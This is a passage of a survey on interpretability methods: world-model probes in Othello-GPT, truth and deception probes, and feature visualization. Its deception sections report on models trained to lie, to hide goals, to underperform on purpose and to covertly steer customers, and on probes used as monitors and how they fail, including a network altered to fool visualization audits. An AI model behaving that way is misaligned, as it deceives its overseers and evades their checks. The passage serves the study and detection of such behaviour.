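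In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron to predict, from the board state, how strongly it responds. The trees predicted well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons tied to one pattern and measured the probability the model gave to the move that pattern makes legal. Away from the centre of the board, this probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases, compared with 8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The rules therefore affect the model's predictions, but in most cases something else kept the probability from falling that far.

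These findings don't necessarily mean that Othello-GPT has no real model of the game, though people sometimes read them that way. A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that an ordinary program for checking legal moves would also look like a mass of unrelated local rules if it ran all its checks at once. Another noted that a transformer can't feed its finished board from one move into the calculation of the next, so a step-by-step algorithm may not be available to it. The local rules also seem compatible with a board representation, since some write to it and others read from it.

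There is better evidence that the network doesn't rely only on the board to predict moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 onward, the network often computes the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the network may be able to predict moves without the full board. But editing the network's representation of the board still worked in this part of the game, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit, so the network may use both methods.

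Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied how Othello-GPT handles the rules of the game. The total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game, to 7.1% at move 58. Linear probes could tell legal moves from illegal ones, and could also distinguish three kinds of illegal move: those to an occupied square, those that trap nothing, and those that would be legal only for the other player. Cao and colleagues did not test whether the directions found by the probes have any causal effect, and leave this to future work.

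### Does the network behave as if it had a board?

Another way to settle the argument is to ignore the activations and test behavior. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A network with a coherent model of the game should then allow the same continuations, however the board came about. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this into a "compression" test and ran it on Li and colleagues' two networks:

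1. Simulate 1,000 random games and choose a board that at least two of them reached by different moves.
2. Give the network the first list of moves and sample 30 continuations to the end of the game, allowing only moves with a probability above 1%.
3. Give it the second list, and check that every move in those continuations still has a probability above 1%.
4. If even one move falls short, the network fails on that pair.

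They also tried "detours", replacing some of the network's moves with random legal ones and checking whether the rest of its game stayed legal.

| Test | Championship network | Synthetic-game network |
|---|---|---|
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Legal games, no detours | 100% | 100% |
| Legal games, 1% of moves replaced | 66% | 99% |
| Legal games, 10% of moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

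The score of zero probably makes the championship network look worse than it is. Experts avoid bad moves, so the network may give a legal but poor move a probability close to the 1% threshold, and a slight difference between the two lists could push it below. But the network also failed the detour test, which has no such threshold. This is a serious warning about probes, because a nonlinear probe could read over 90% of the squares from this network. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in a transformer trained on the shortest routes between points in Manhattan. A probe correctly identified the route's current intersection 91% of the time, but the transformer's compression score was 0.10.

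The network trained on synthetic games, which most of the work on Othello-GPT uses, passed easily. But a network can follow the rules of a game without drawing on the board when it learns something new. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving every board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuning networks on a few labelled games, repeating the process with many sets of labels. If a network generalises from the board, it should make the same prediction for two games that reach the same board, and often make different predictions for games that reach different boards.

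A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained networks tended to lump together different boards that have the same legal next moves, which is perhaps unsurprising because they were trained only to predict legal moves. This result doesn't contradict the editing experiments, which test what a network uses for its original task, but it counts against the stronger claim that learning to predict moves gives a network a general-purpose model of the board.

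Vafa and colleagues reported a similar failure in a transformer trained on planetary orbits. It predicted positions almost perfectly, but when they fine-tuned it to predict forces, its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed this to the setup, which had divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 separate tokens, so the network had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. With continuous coordinates, some noise in training and access only to the most recent positions, their transformers did develop representations of Newtonian forces. With a longer history, the transformers fitted ellipses instead. This is a good reply for planets, but it's less clear how these changes would help with Othello, where the 60 tokens already match the 60 playable squares.

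In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) defend the original claim on other grounds. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the board's layout. This makes it unlikely that Li and colleagues' result was specific to one network, but it doesn't answer the objection about new tasks.

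### Places and dates

Language models also learn from text about a world they don't observe directly. Gurnee and Tegmark, in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), ran the names of places, people, artworks and news events through Llama-2 models, and trained linear probes to predict coordinates or dates from the activation at the last token of each name. For places around the world, the probe on the largest model explained 91% of the variation in coordinates. Garg found that the spelling of the names alone could explain 61%. The probes still recovered most of what spelling left unexplained, so the model seems to add geographical knowledge beyond what spelling provides. For places within New York City, the probe explained 36% and spelling 33%, so there is no good evidence that the model has a map of the city. None of these scores shows that Llama-2 uses the coordinates or dates.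 There is some evidence that a different model, OLMo2-7B, uses a related property, the year given in a prompt. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports interventions on a small linear subspace that encodes this year, and concludes that the model uses it to choose verb tense.

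## Probes for truth and deception

Researchers can check a probe's answers about city locations, Othello boards or the truth of simple statements, because they can find the correct answers independently. But people who build truth probes mostly want to know whether a language model has encoded a statement as true, especially when the model outputs the opposite or when nobody knows the right answer, and no dataset has labels for what a model has encoded.

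### A search without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a probe for truth without using labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. A probe that detects truth from the activations should therefore give the two probabilities that add up to 1.

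They took yes-or-no questions and wrote each one out twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" (*x*⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (*x*⁻). They ran both texts through the model and saved the activation at the last token. The most obvious difference between the two activations is that one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". They then trained a linear probe *p*, whose output lies between 0 and 1, to minimise this loss over all the questions:

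*L* = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises a probe unless one of the two probabilities is close to 0. Neither term uses the correct answers. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that outputs 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25.

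Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In the most interesting result, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one in UnifiedQA's prompt. The model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is limited evidence that CCS can separate what a model knows from what it outputs, because the model behaved similarly when the earlier answers were correct. The added questions may simply have confused it. CCS was also robust only on activations from the encoder, the part of the network that reads the input. On the decoder's activations, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

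### Any feature will do

Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model would be consistent in the way truth is. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't support this argument. For any yes-or-no property *h* of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe can output *h* for *x*⁺ and 1 − *h* for *x*⁻. The consistency loss is then [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = 0. One of *h* and 1 − *h* is always 0, so the confidence loss is also 0 and the probe gets a perfect score. A second theorem covers probes with intermediate outputs. It shows that for any CCS probe, there is another that predicts any chosen property and has the same loss, under a slightly corrected version of the loss.

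The theorems show only that such probes exist, not that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The CCS probes then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many predicted the added word perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. CCS predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the answer at the end of the text. In another version, Alice gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes then got companies wrong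 and other topics right, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights.

CCS also made similar predictions to principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which activations vary most and uses no logical constraints. CCS therefore seems to detect whichever feature is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference between the paired activations, and that CCS relies on the next most salient difference being knowledge.

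Adding more rules of logic probably wouldn't fix this. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out that for any property *P* of a statement *x*,

Pr(*x* and *P*) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*) = 1

So "true and commonly believed" passes the test just as well as "true". Farquhar and colleagues add that there is good reason to expect a model trained on the internet to represent what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and those beliefs may also be perfectly consistent. This seems a more serious problem than "Banana", since nobody has to add these features deliberately.

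### Labels and the word "not"

Supervised probes avoid this problem but can fail on negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on LLaMA 30b, using several thousand labelled statements collected by Azaria and Mitchell, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". At the last layer, the probes classified 83% of statements about science correctly, although their training data came from other subjects. Their accuracy on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", was only 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to only 53%.

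CCS did no better on simple statements and their negations, scoring 50% to 57%. The lowest possible score is 50%, because the researchers choose after the fact which of the probe's two answers means "true". The probe had learned to detect the word "not". At the last layer, it gave an average probability of 0.97 to sentences without a negation and 0.04 to sentences with one.

More varied training data can remove this particular shortcut, but researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled. Among those statements, the true ones are also easy to verify online, accepted by the scientific community and alike in many other ways. On the disputed or unknown questions for which people want a truth probe, a statement can be true without having these properties.

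### Truth directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to rule out some of these alternatives. They used templates to write simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger. They also made negated versions, and joined statements about cities with "and" and "or". To test whether the probes detected only how probable a text was, they built a control set of nonfactual text that ended in either a very likely or an unlikely word. The negated statements also help with this, because the most probable continuation can be false. For example, LLaMA-2-70B's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France.

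Patching showed that activations at the end of a statement influenced whether the model went on to label it TRUE or FALSE, so Marks and Tegmark probed there. Besides ordinary linear probes and CCS, they used what they call a mass-mean probe. Its direction is the average activation of the true statements minus the average for the false ones:

*θ* = *μ*⁺ − *μ*⁻

In the 13B and 70B versions of LLaMA-2, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy, which is hard to explain by anything specific to numbers. In the 13B model, however, "larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated into true and false along opposite directions, while in the 70B model they shared one direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models develop a more general representation of truth.

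They then intervened by adding *θ* to the activations for false statements about Spanish words and subtracting it for true ones. In this table, 0 means the model's answer did not change, and 1 means it labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse.

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
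| Cities and negations, ordinary linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities and negations, mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The third row is good evidence that the model uses the direction, because a direction found with statements about cities also worked on Spanish vocabulary. The direction in the last row distinguishes likely text from unlikely text and classifies truth poorly, yet it still changed the answers substantially, possibly because truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) for un-negated Spanish translations. So a successful intervention doesn't prove that a direction represents what its label suggests. Marks and Tegmark also accept that their uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

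Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, offer an explanation for why a network trained to predict words would encode truth. True statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, so tracking whether the text so far has been true helps a model predict what comes next. They trained a one-layer transformer on data with this pattern. It first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a direction.

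### Staged lies

A model can also output something false because it has the fact wrong, so falsehood alone isn't evidence of deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe for deception itself on Llama 3.3 70B. Their training pairs used prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive. One such prompt, reproduced in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), begins "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world." They followed each prompt with a factual statement cut off five words before its end, such as "The blue whale is the". The probe learned to distinguish the two kinds of prompt using the activations at the last five tokens. To score a new reply, the researchers averaged the probe's output over the reply's tokens.

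They then tested the probe in situations where the model deceived without being told to, such as insider trading. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies, they reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, repeated the work in *Did you lie?* and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies.

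It's less clear what these probes detect. The labels record which instruction the researcher gave, so the probe may partly detect that the model is playing a dishonest character. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, which tested probes for Gemma 2 9B on ten deception datasets, concludes that they detect intent rather than particular content, but still recommends separate probes for different kinds of deception. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that a probe that detects deception well does not necessarily supply a direction that steers the behavior. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, showed that some models reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false, so a probe for falsehood would miss this kind of deception.

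### Lies instilled by training

Suppose developers fine-tune a model to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It might instead now represent the sky as green, or have merely learned to produce the sentence. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. If a deception detector doesn't flag such models, the reason may be that they aren't lying.

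Researchers trained 13 models and checked whether the models held the relevant beliefs. One kind of model denies knowing the user's gender but acts on the belief that the user is female. When a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending, and its written reasoning mentions that the user is female.

Across 31 models, detectors of prompted lies generally did better on more capable models. They did much worse on the 13 trained models. The balanced accuracy of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. A new probe, which reads the activation at the model's answer to "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had kept only lies that showed up in that reasoning. Training doesn't explain the whole drop, because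 the older probe was also near chance when a prompt told an ordinary model to keep the user's gender secret. The new probe scored 0.85 in that case.

The newest results are considerably better. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts for *Telling FIBS*. Half of the transcripts contain a statement that the model should know to be false, usually because it contradicts something earlier in the transcript. They trained larger probes on about 153,000 of these transcripts. The probes read six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. After a reply, they added a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

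The researchers used these probes to monitor AI agents that had been told to carry out a secret second task. In one set of tests, the best probes reached an AUROC (the chance that a random guilty example scores higher than a random innocent one) of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the guilty steps than a monitor built on the language model Kimi K3. Long episodes remain a problem. In the other set of tests, general questions about misbehavior produced false alarms, so the researchers had to ask specifically about a hidden side task.

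They also tested lies that nobody could detect from the words alone. For example, two models may both deny having a hidden goal that only one of them has. Across eight models with hidden goals, seven of which followed Cooney and colleagues' designs, the AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender models, and 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics. Cooney and colleagues' own probes had reached about 0.75 on their trained models. The newer probes also did well on false answers that no researcher had staged, which Chinese models gave to politically sensitive questions. Their AUROC there was at least 0.98 on every model but the smallest.

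But much the same information was available without a probe, in the models' output probabilities. Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared the probabilities that each model gave to "Yes" and "No" as its own answer to the follow-up question. On the hidden-goal models, this comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

### When a decodable state counts as a belief

All these probes learn from labels or rules that describe something other than the state they are meant to find. Marks and Tegmark's labels record what is true, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' labels record what the researcher staged, but people want to make claims about what the model takes to be true or intends. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the gap with a man who forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and reversing the answer. The man's forecasts are accurate and depend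 entirely on his uncle's answers, but the uncle believes the opposite and buys shares accordingly. A probe could likewise turn activations into accurate probabilities that play no part in the network's behavior.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal state a belief, each a matter of degree. The state should be accurate about things the model is in a position to know. It should be coherent, so that a statement, its negation and its paraphrases get compatible values. It should be uniform, encoded the same way whether the subject is cities or numbers. The model should also use it as a belief when producing its output.

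The uniformity requirement is partly practical. A network that encoded truth differently for every subject might still keep track of it, but researchers could not tell which statements it represented as true on a new subject. Use is the hardest requirement to test. Accurate beliefs help both honest and deceptive models but lead them to say different things, so researchers cannot predict a belief's effect on output as easily as they can predict that a plural subject should make "are" more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine weakening a model's belief that umbrellas keep people dry and then asking it what to take out in the rain. If it now recommends a newspaper, it was using the belief. Marks and Tegmark's interventions meet a narrower version of this test, since they changed only whether the model labelled a statement TRUE or FALSE. LLaMA-2-70B's truth direction thus comes fairly close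 to a belief about simple facts, but there is much less evidence that it affects anything the model does beyond labelling statements.

Hollinsworth and colleagues use more practical criteria. They count a model as believing something if the context clearly establishes it, if the model reliably gives that answer once any pressure to lie is removed, or if the model could not have done well in training without absorbing it. The last criterion is the least secure. When their probe failed on the model trained to underperform at mathematics, they argued that the model did not necessarily believe it had this goal. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the context included an example of the underperformance. They may well be right, but it is too easy to explain away a probe's failures by saying the labels are wrong.

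A probe's result may depend on the character the model adopts. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained another model to steer enterprise customers toward a fictional cloud company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the probe flagged 94% of the model's denials to enterprise customers and only 2% of the same denials to free users. They suggest that the character the model adopts with free users "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, the probe was right to treat those denials as honest, but an auditor who tested the model only as a free user would have found almost nothing.

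## Generating the image that excites a unit most

Activation maximization, also called feature visualization, starts from a unit, whereas probing starts from a chosen property. A program generates an image that makes the unit respond strongly, as a clue to what the unit detects. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the idea to a 1950s neuroscience experiment in which Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex. One cell fired strongly for a bar of light at a particular angle, so the bar was that cell's preferred input.

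Researchers can search existing photographs for an artificial unit's preferred inputs in the same way, but a photograph contains many things at once. If a unit responds to a photograph of a lawn mower on grass, it may be detecting the mower or the grass. Olah and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argued that generating an image from scratch separates what causes a unit to respond from what only tends to appear alongside the cause. This is the main reason to prefer generated images, and it can be tested.

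### Following the gradient

The method uses the same machinery as training, but it changes the image and leaves the weights alone:

1. Fill an image *x* with random noise.
2. Run it through the network and record the unit's activation, *a*(*x*).
3. Work backwards through the network to find how much a small change in each pixel would raise or lower *a*(*x*). These numbers are the gradient.
4. Change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, while also reducing a penalty *R*(*x*) on images that look unnatural.
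5. Repeat until the activation is high enough or the steps run out.

Each step computes

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *ε*₁ ∂*a*(*x*ₜ)/∂*x*ₜ − *ε*₂ ∂*R*(*x*ₜ)/∂*x*ₜ

where *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ set the size of the two changes.

Without the penalty, the generated image is usually meaningless to people. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune show an example generated for the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an eight-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. CaffeNet classifies the image as a bell pepper, but people see only fine-grained noise.

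This happens because an image contains so many numbers. Suppose a unit multiplies each of the 154,587 numbers in a 227×227 colour image by either 0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. If the image's numbers range from 0 to 1, changing each by 0.01 in the right direction raises the activation by about 15, and nobody would notice the difference. Following the gradient produces this kind of change. Most images that excite a unit don't look like anything recognizable, and nothing steers a search that starts from noise toward the few that do.

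### What the hand-written penalties repaired

Researchers therefore added rules about what natural images look like.

| Tool | What it does | What it repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity penalty | Penalises very large pixel values | Glaring colours |
| Total variation | Penalises differences between neighbouring pixels | Fine noise |
| Blur | Blurs the image slightly at each step | Fine noise; also helps larger shapes to form |
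| Jitter, rotation and scaling | Moves or resizes the image at random before each step | Patterns that work only at one exact position |
| Fixed frequency magnitudes | Keeps the strength of fine and coarse detail constant, and changes only where it falls | Build-up of fine detail |

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes a form of jitter that optimises a random 227×227 region of a 272×272-pixel canvas at each step. The images come out crisp, but jitter doesn't fix unnatural colours or stop fragments from repeating without forming a sensible whole. Combining it with a blur that gradually weakens gave better large-scale structure. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) combined random scaling, jitter and blur, but its images still had fine patterns caused by the network's filters skipping positions as they move across the image.

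These tools also influence the answer. For example, a unit might see four pixels in a row, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and compute 3*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 3*x*₃ − *x*₄. The stripes (1, 0, 1, 0) give the highest possible activation, 6, while an all-white patch gives 4. The differences between neighbours add up to 3 for the stripes and 0 for the white patch. If the program subtracts twice that total as a penalty, the stripes score 6 − 6 = 0 and the white patch still scores 4. The program then draws the white patch, which is smoother but is not the image that excites the unit most. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) argues more generally that such a penalty is already an interpretation, made before anyone looks at the picture.

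### Searching the input of an image generator

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, replaced most of the hand-written rules with a second network that had learned what photographs look like. This generator, *G*, turns a code *y* of 4,096 numbers into an image. The program searches for the best code instead of the best pixels:

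maximise over *y*:  *a*(*G*(*y*)) − *λ*‖*y*‖

The weights of both networks stay fixed. The gradient runs from the unit back through the target model to the image, then through the generator to the code. The method still uses some hand-written rules. The second term slightly penalizes large codes, with *λ* = 0.005, and the program keeps each number in the code within a range based on real photographs.

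Dosovitskiy and Brox had already trained the generator on ImageNet, the collection of about 1.3 million photographs also used to train CaffeNet. The generator learned to reconstruct each photograph from CaffeNet's sixth-layer activation. Its training objective favored images that matched the original's pixels, produced similar activations in an earlier part of CaffeNet, and were classified as real by another network that was being trained to tell generated images from real ones.

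The results looked far more like photographs than earlier visualizations. Many of the images for CaffeNet's output units showed a single coherent object, such as a table lamp. The same generator worked well on a network of nearly the same design that classified pictures of places. Image quality fell for GoogLeNet (another name for InceptionV1) and fell further for ResNet-50, whose design is less like CaffeNet's. So a poor image may only mean that the generator doesn't suit the network.

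The method also led Nguyen and colleagues to at least one finding they could check independently. When they generated videos for a network that recognises human activities, the frames didn't follow smoothly from one another. They then shuffled a real video, and the network's decision barely changed, so it was ignoring the order of the frames.

However, a striking image may not be specific to its unit. An image generated to maximise CaffeNet's output for "hartebeest", a kind of antelope, can excite the "impala" unit even more. Nguyen and colleagues also chose their settings by how good the images looked, and found no correlation between how recognisable an image was and how strongly it excited the unit.

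### Two tools on one unit

Nguyen and colleagues compared their learned generator's images with earlier ones for the same CaffeNet output units. For "bell pepper", several of the hand-written methods tend to scatter pieces of pepper around the image. The generator's images generally had more natural colours and a more realistic overall structure. Nguyen and colleagues judged their own method clearly better by appearance, but acknowledged that this judgement was subjective.

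The two kinds of picture also support different conclusions about the network. Scattered pieces suggest that CaffeNet recognises a pepper by local details such as shiny green skin, as some researchers had concluded from earlier visualizations. Nguyen and colleagues concluded from their images that the output units capture the structure of whole objects. But the generator had learned from photographs of whole objects, so the structure might have come from the generator instead of the units.

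They tested this by training three new networks, each on 1,000 ordinary categories and 1,000 altered ones. They made the altered categories by cutting photographs into quarters and rearranging them for the first network, swapping the colour channels for the second, and blurring the photographs for the third. The same generator then produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail for the units trained on altered images, and normal-looking images for the others.

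In another test, they looked at categories whose visualizations lacked a clear view of the whole object. Only 2% of the school bus photographs showed the bus in a standard view, compared with 31% for table lamps. When they moved the standard views into a separate category and retrained the network, visualizations of the unit for the new category showed entire buses with wheels and windows.

This is good evidence that the generator doesn't impose natural structure on every unit, but weaker evidence about any particular detail in a generated picture. If a unit responded equally to a whole pepper and to scattered pieces, the generator would probably still draw the whole pepper, because it learned to draw whole objects. The simplest check would be to cut up the generated picture and measure the unit's response again.

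The results were closer for units inside the network. Nguyen and colleagues compared their images with those from an older method, which used total variation and started from an average of real photographs. Both methods often revealed the same feature for a given unit. The generator's colours and textures were more realistic, but it drew the faces of people and animals badly, so the older method was better for units that detect faces.

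### Can people use the pictures?

Attractive pictures are useful only if they help someone predict what a unit will do. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this with units from InceptionV1. Each unit was a whole channel, measured by one detector's average response across all positions in the image. Participants saw nine images that excited the unit strongly and nine that excited it very little, then had to choose which of two new photographs excited it strongly. The example images were either generated with Olah and Schubert's method, which relies on hand-written rules, or taken from the ImageNet photographs that excited the unit most and least.

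| Example images | Generated | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak, first experiment (10 people) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine strong and nine weak, second experiment (23 people) | 72% | 91% |
| One strong, second experiment | 64% | 73% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the generated images did help. But the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, helped more. In the first experiment, people answered about 3.7 seconds faster with the photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and units that looked especially easy to interpret gave no significant advantage.

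Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage when the test images are also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images, which seems right. But their test doesn't address the claim that generated images isolate what causes a unit to respond.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested that claim directly. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, hiding a square patch in each. They placed one patch where it reduced the unit's activation most and the other where it reduced activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit detects a dog's eye rather than the whole dog should do well at this.

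Fifty people took the test in each of five conditions. Those who saw generated images answered correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw no examples. Ordinary photographs, a mixture of photographs and generated images, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch all gave 66% to 67%. The rule "choose the copy that hides less of the main object" scored 63% without using any information about the unit. Two of the researchers also took the test and did only slightly better than the public. The patches were large and all the same size, so a finer test might reveal a difference, but this one doesn't support the idea that generated images show what causes a unit to respond better than photographs do.

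Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that none of the newer networks they tested was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, although extra units might have reduced the need for superposition in larger networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks, using a task like Borowski and colleagues'. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to the more accurate ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on all of them, though the newest designs were slightly harder to interpret. Photographs again helped people more than generated images did on every network tested with both.

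The scores also depended on an easy test, in which the two photographs in each question were among the most and least exciting in the whole dataset. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's responses. Accuracy fell sharply when people were given photographs as examples, and almost to chance when they were given generated images. People had learned to recognise the few images that excite a unit most, but not how it responds to the rest. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of studies where raters compare written labels with only the most exciting inputs, because this can't detect labels that are too broad or that fail to describe weaker responses.

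All three human studies used Olah and Schubert's images, and none used images from a generator network. They therefore show that photographs worked better than images from a good hand-written method, but not whether Nguyen and colleagues' more realistic images would have done better.

### Visualizations unrelated to normal behavior

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a unit's visualization can have nothing to do with how it handles photographs. They built a new unit *A* that responds to feathers in photographs but produces a visualization of a donut. It combines an existing feather unit *F*, an existing donut unit *D* and a small classifier *E*, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image that activation maximization is generating:

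*B* = max(0, *D* − *kE*)

*C* = max(0, *F* + *kE* − *k*)

*A* = *B* + *C*

The constant *k* must be at least as large as any activation of *D* or *F*. With *k* = 100 and some made-up activations:

| Input | *D* | *F* | *E* | *B* | *C* | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a feather | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise at the start of the search | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

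During the search, *A* always equals *D*, so following the gradient produces an image of a donut. Geirhos and colleagues did this for every output unit of InceptionV1. They could make the search for one unit produce another unit's image, or the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

The trick works only if *E* can always tell photographs from generated images, meaning that no image the search passes through could also occur as a photograph. That seems realistic for a search that starts from noise, since their classifier was right 99.5% of the time. The trick also requires someone to alter the network on purpose. It therefore matters if an outside auditor relies on visualizations to inspect a company's model, but it doesn't show that visualizations of ordinary networks are misleading.

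Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They generated images for ten of its output categories and compared the activations these images produced at each layer with those produced by real photographs. If the network processes a generated cat much as it processes a real one, the two should activate similar units. Through the first two-thirds of the layers, activations from the generated images were no more similar to those from photographs of the same category than activations from photographs of unrelated categories were. Similarity rose only in the last third. This result covers only output units and one visualization method, but it is more worrying than the deliberate trick because nobody had tampered with the network.

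They also proved that the problem is general. Suppose a perfect visualization of a unit *f* gives the image that excites it most, the image that excites it least, and the activation for each. Someone then has to predict *f*(*x*) for a new image *x*. Always guessing the midpoint between the two activations can never be wrong by more than half the range:

error ≤ (*f*_max − *f*_min)/2

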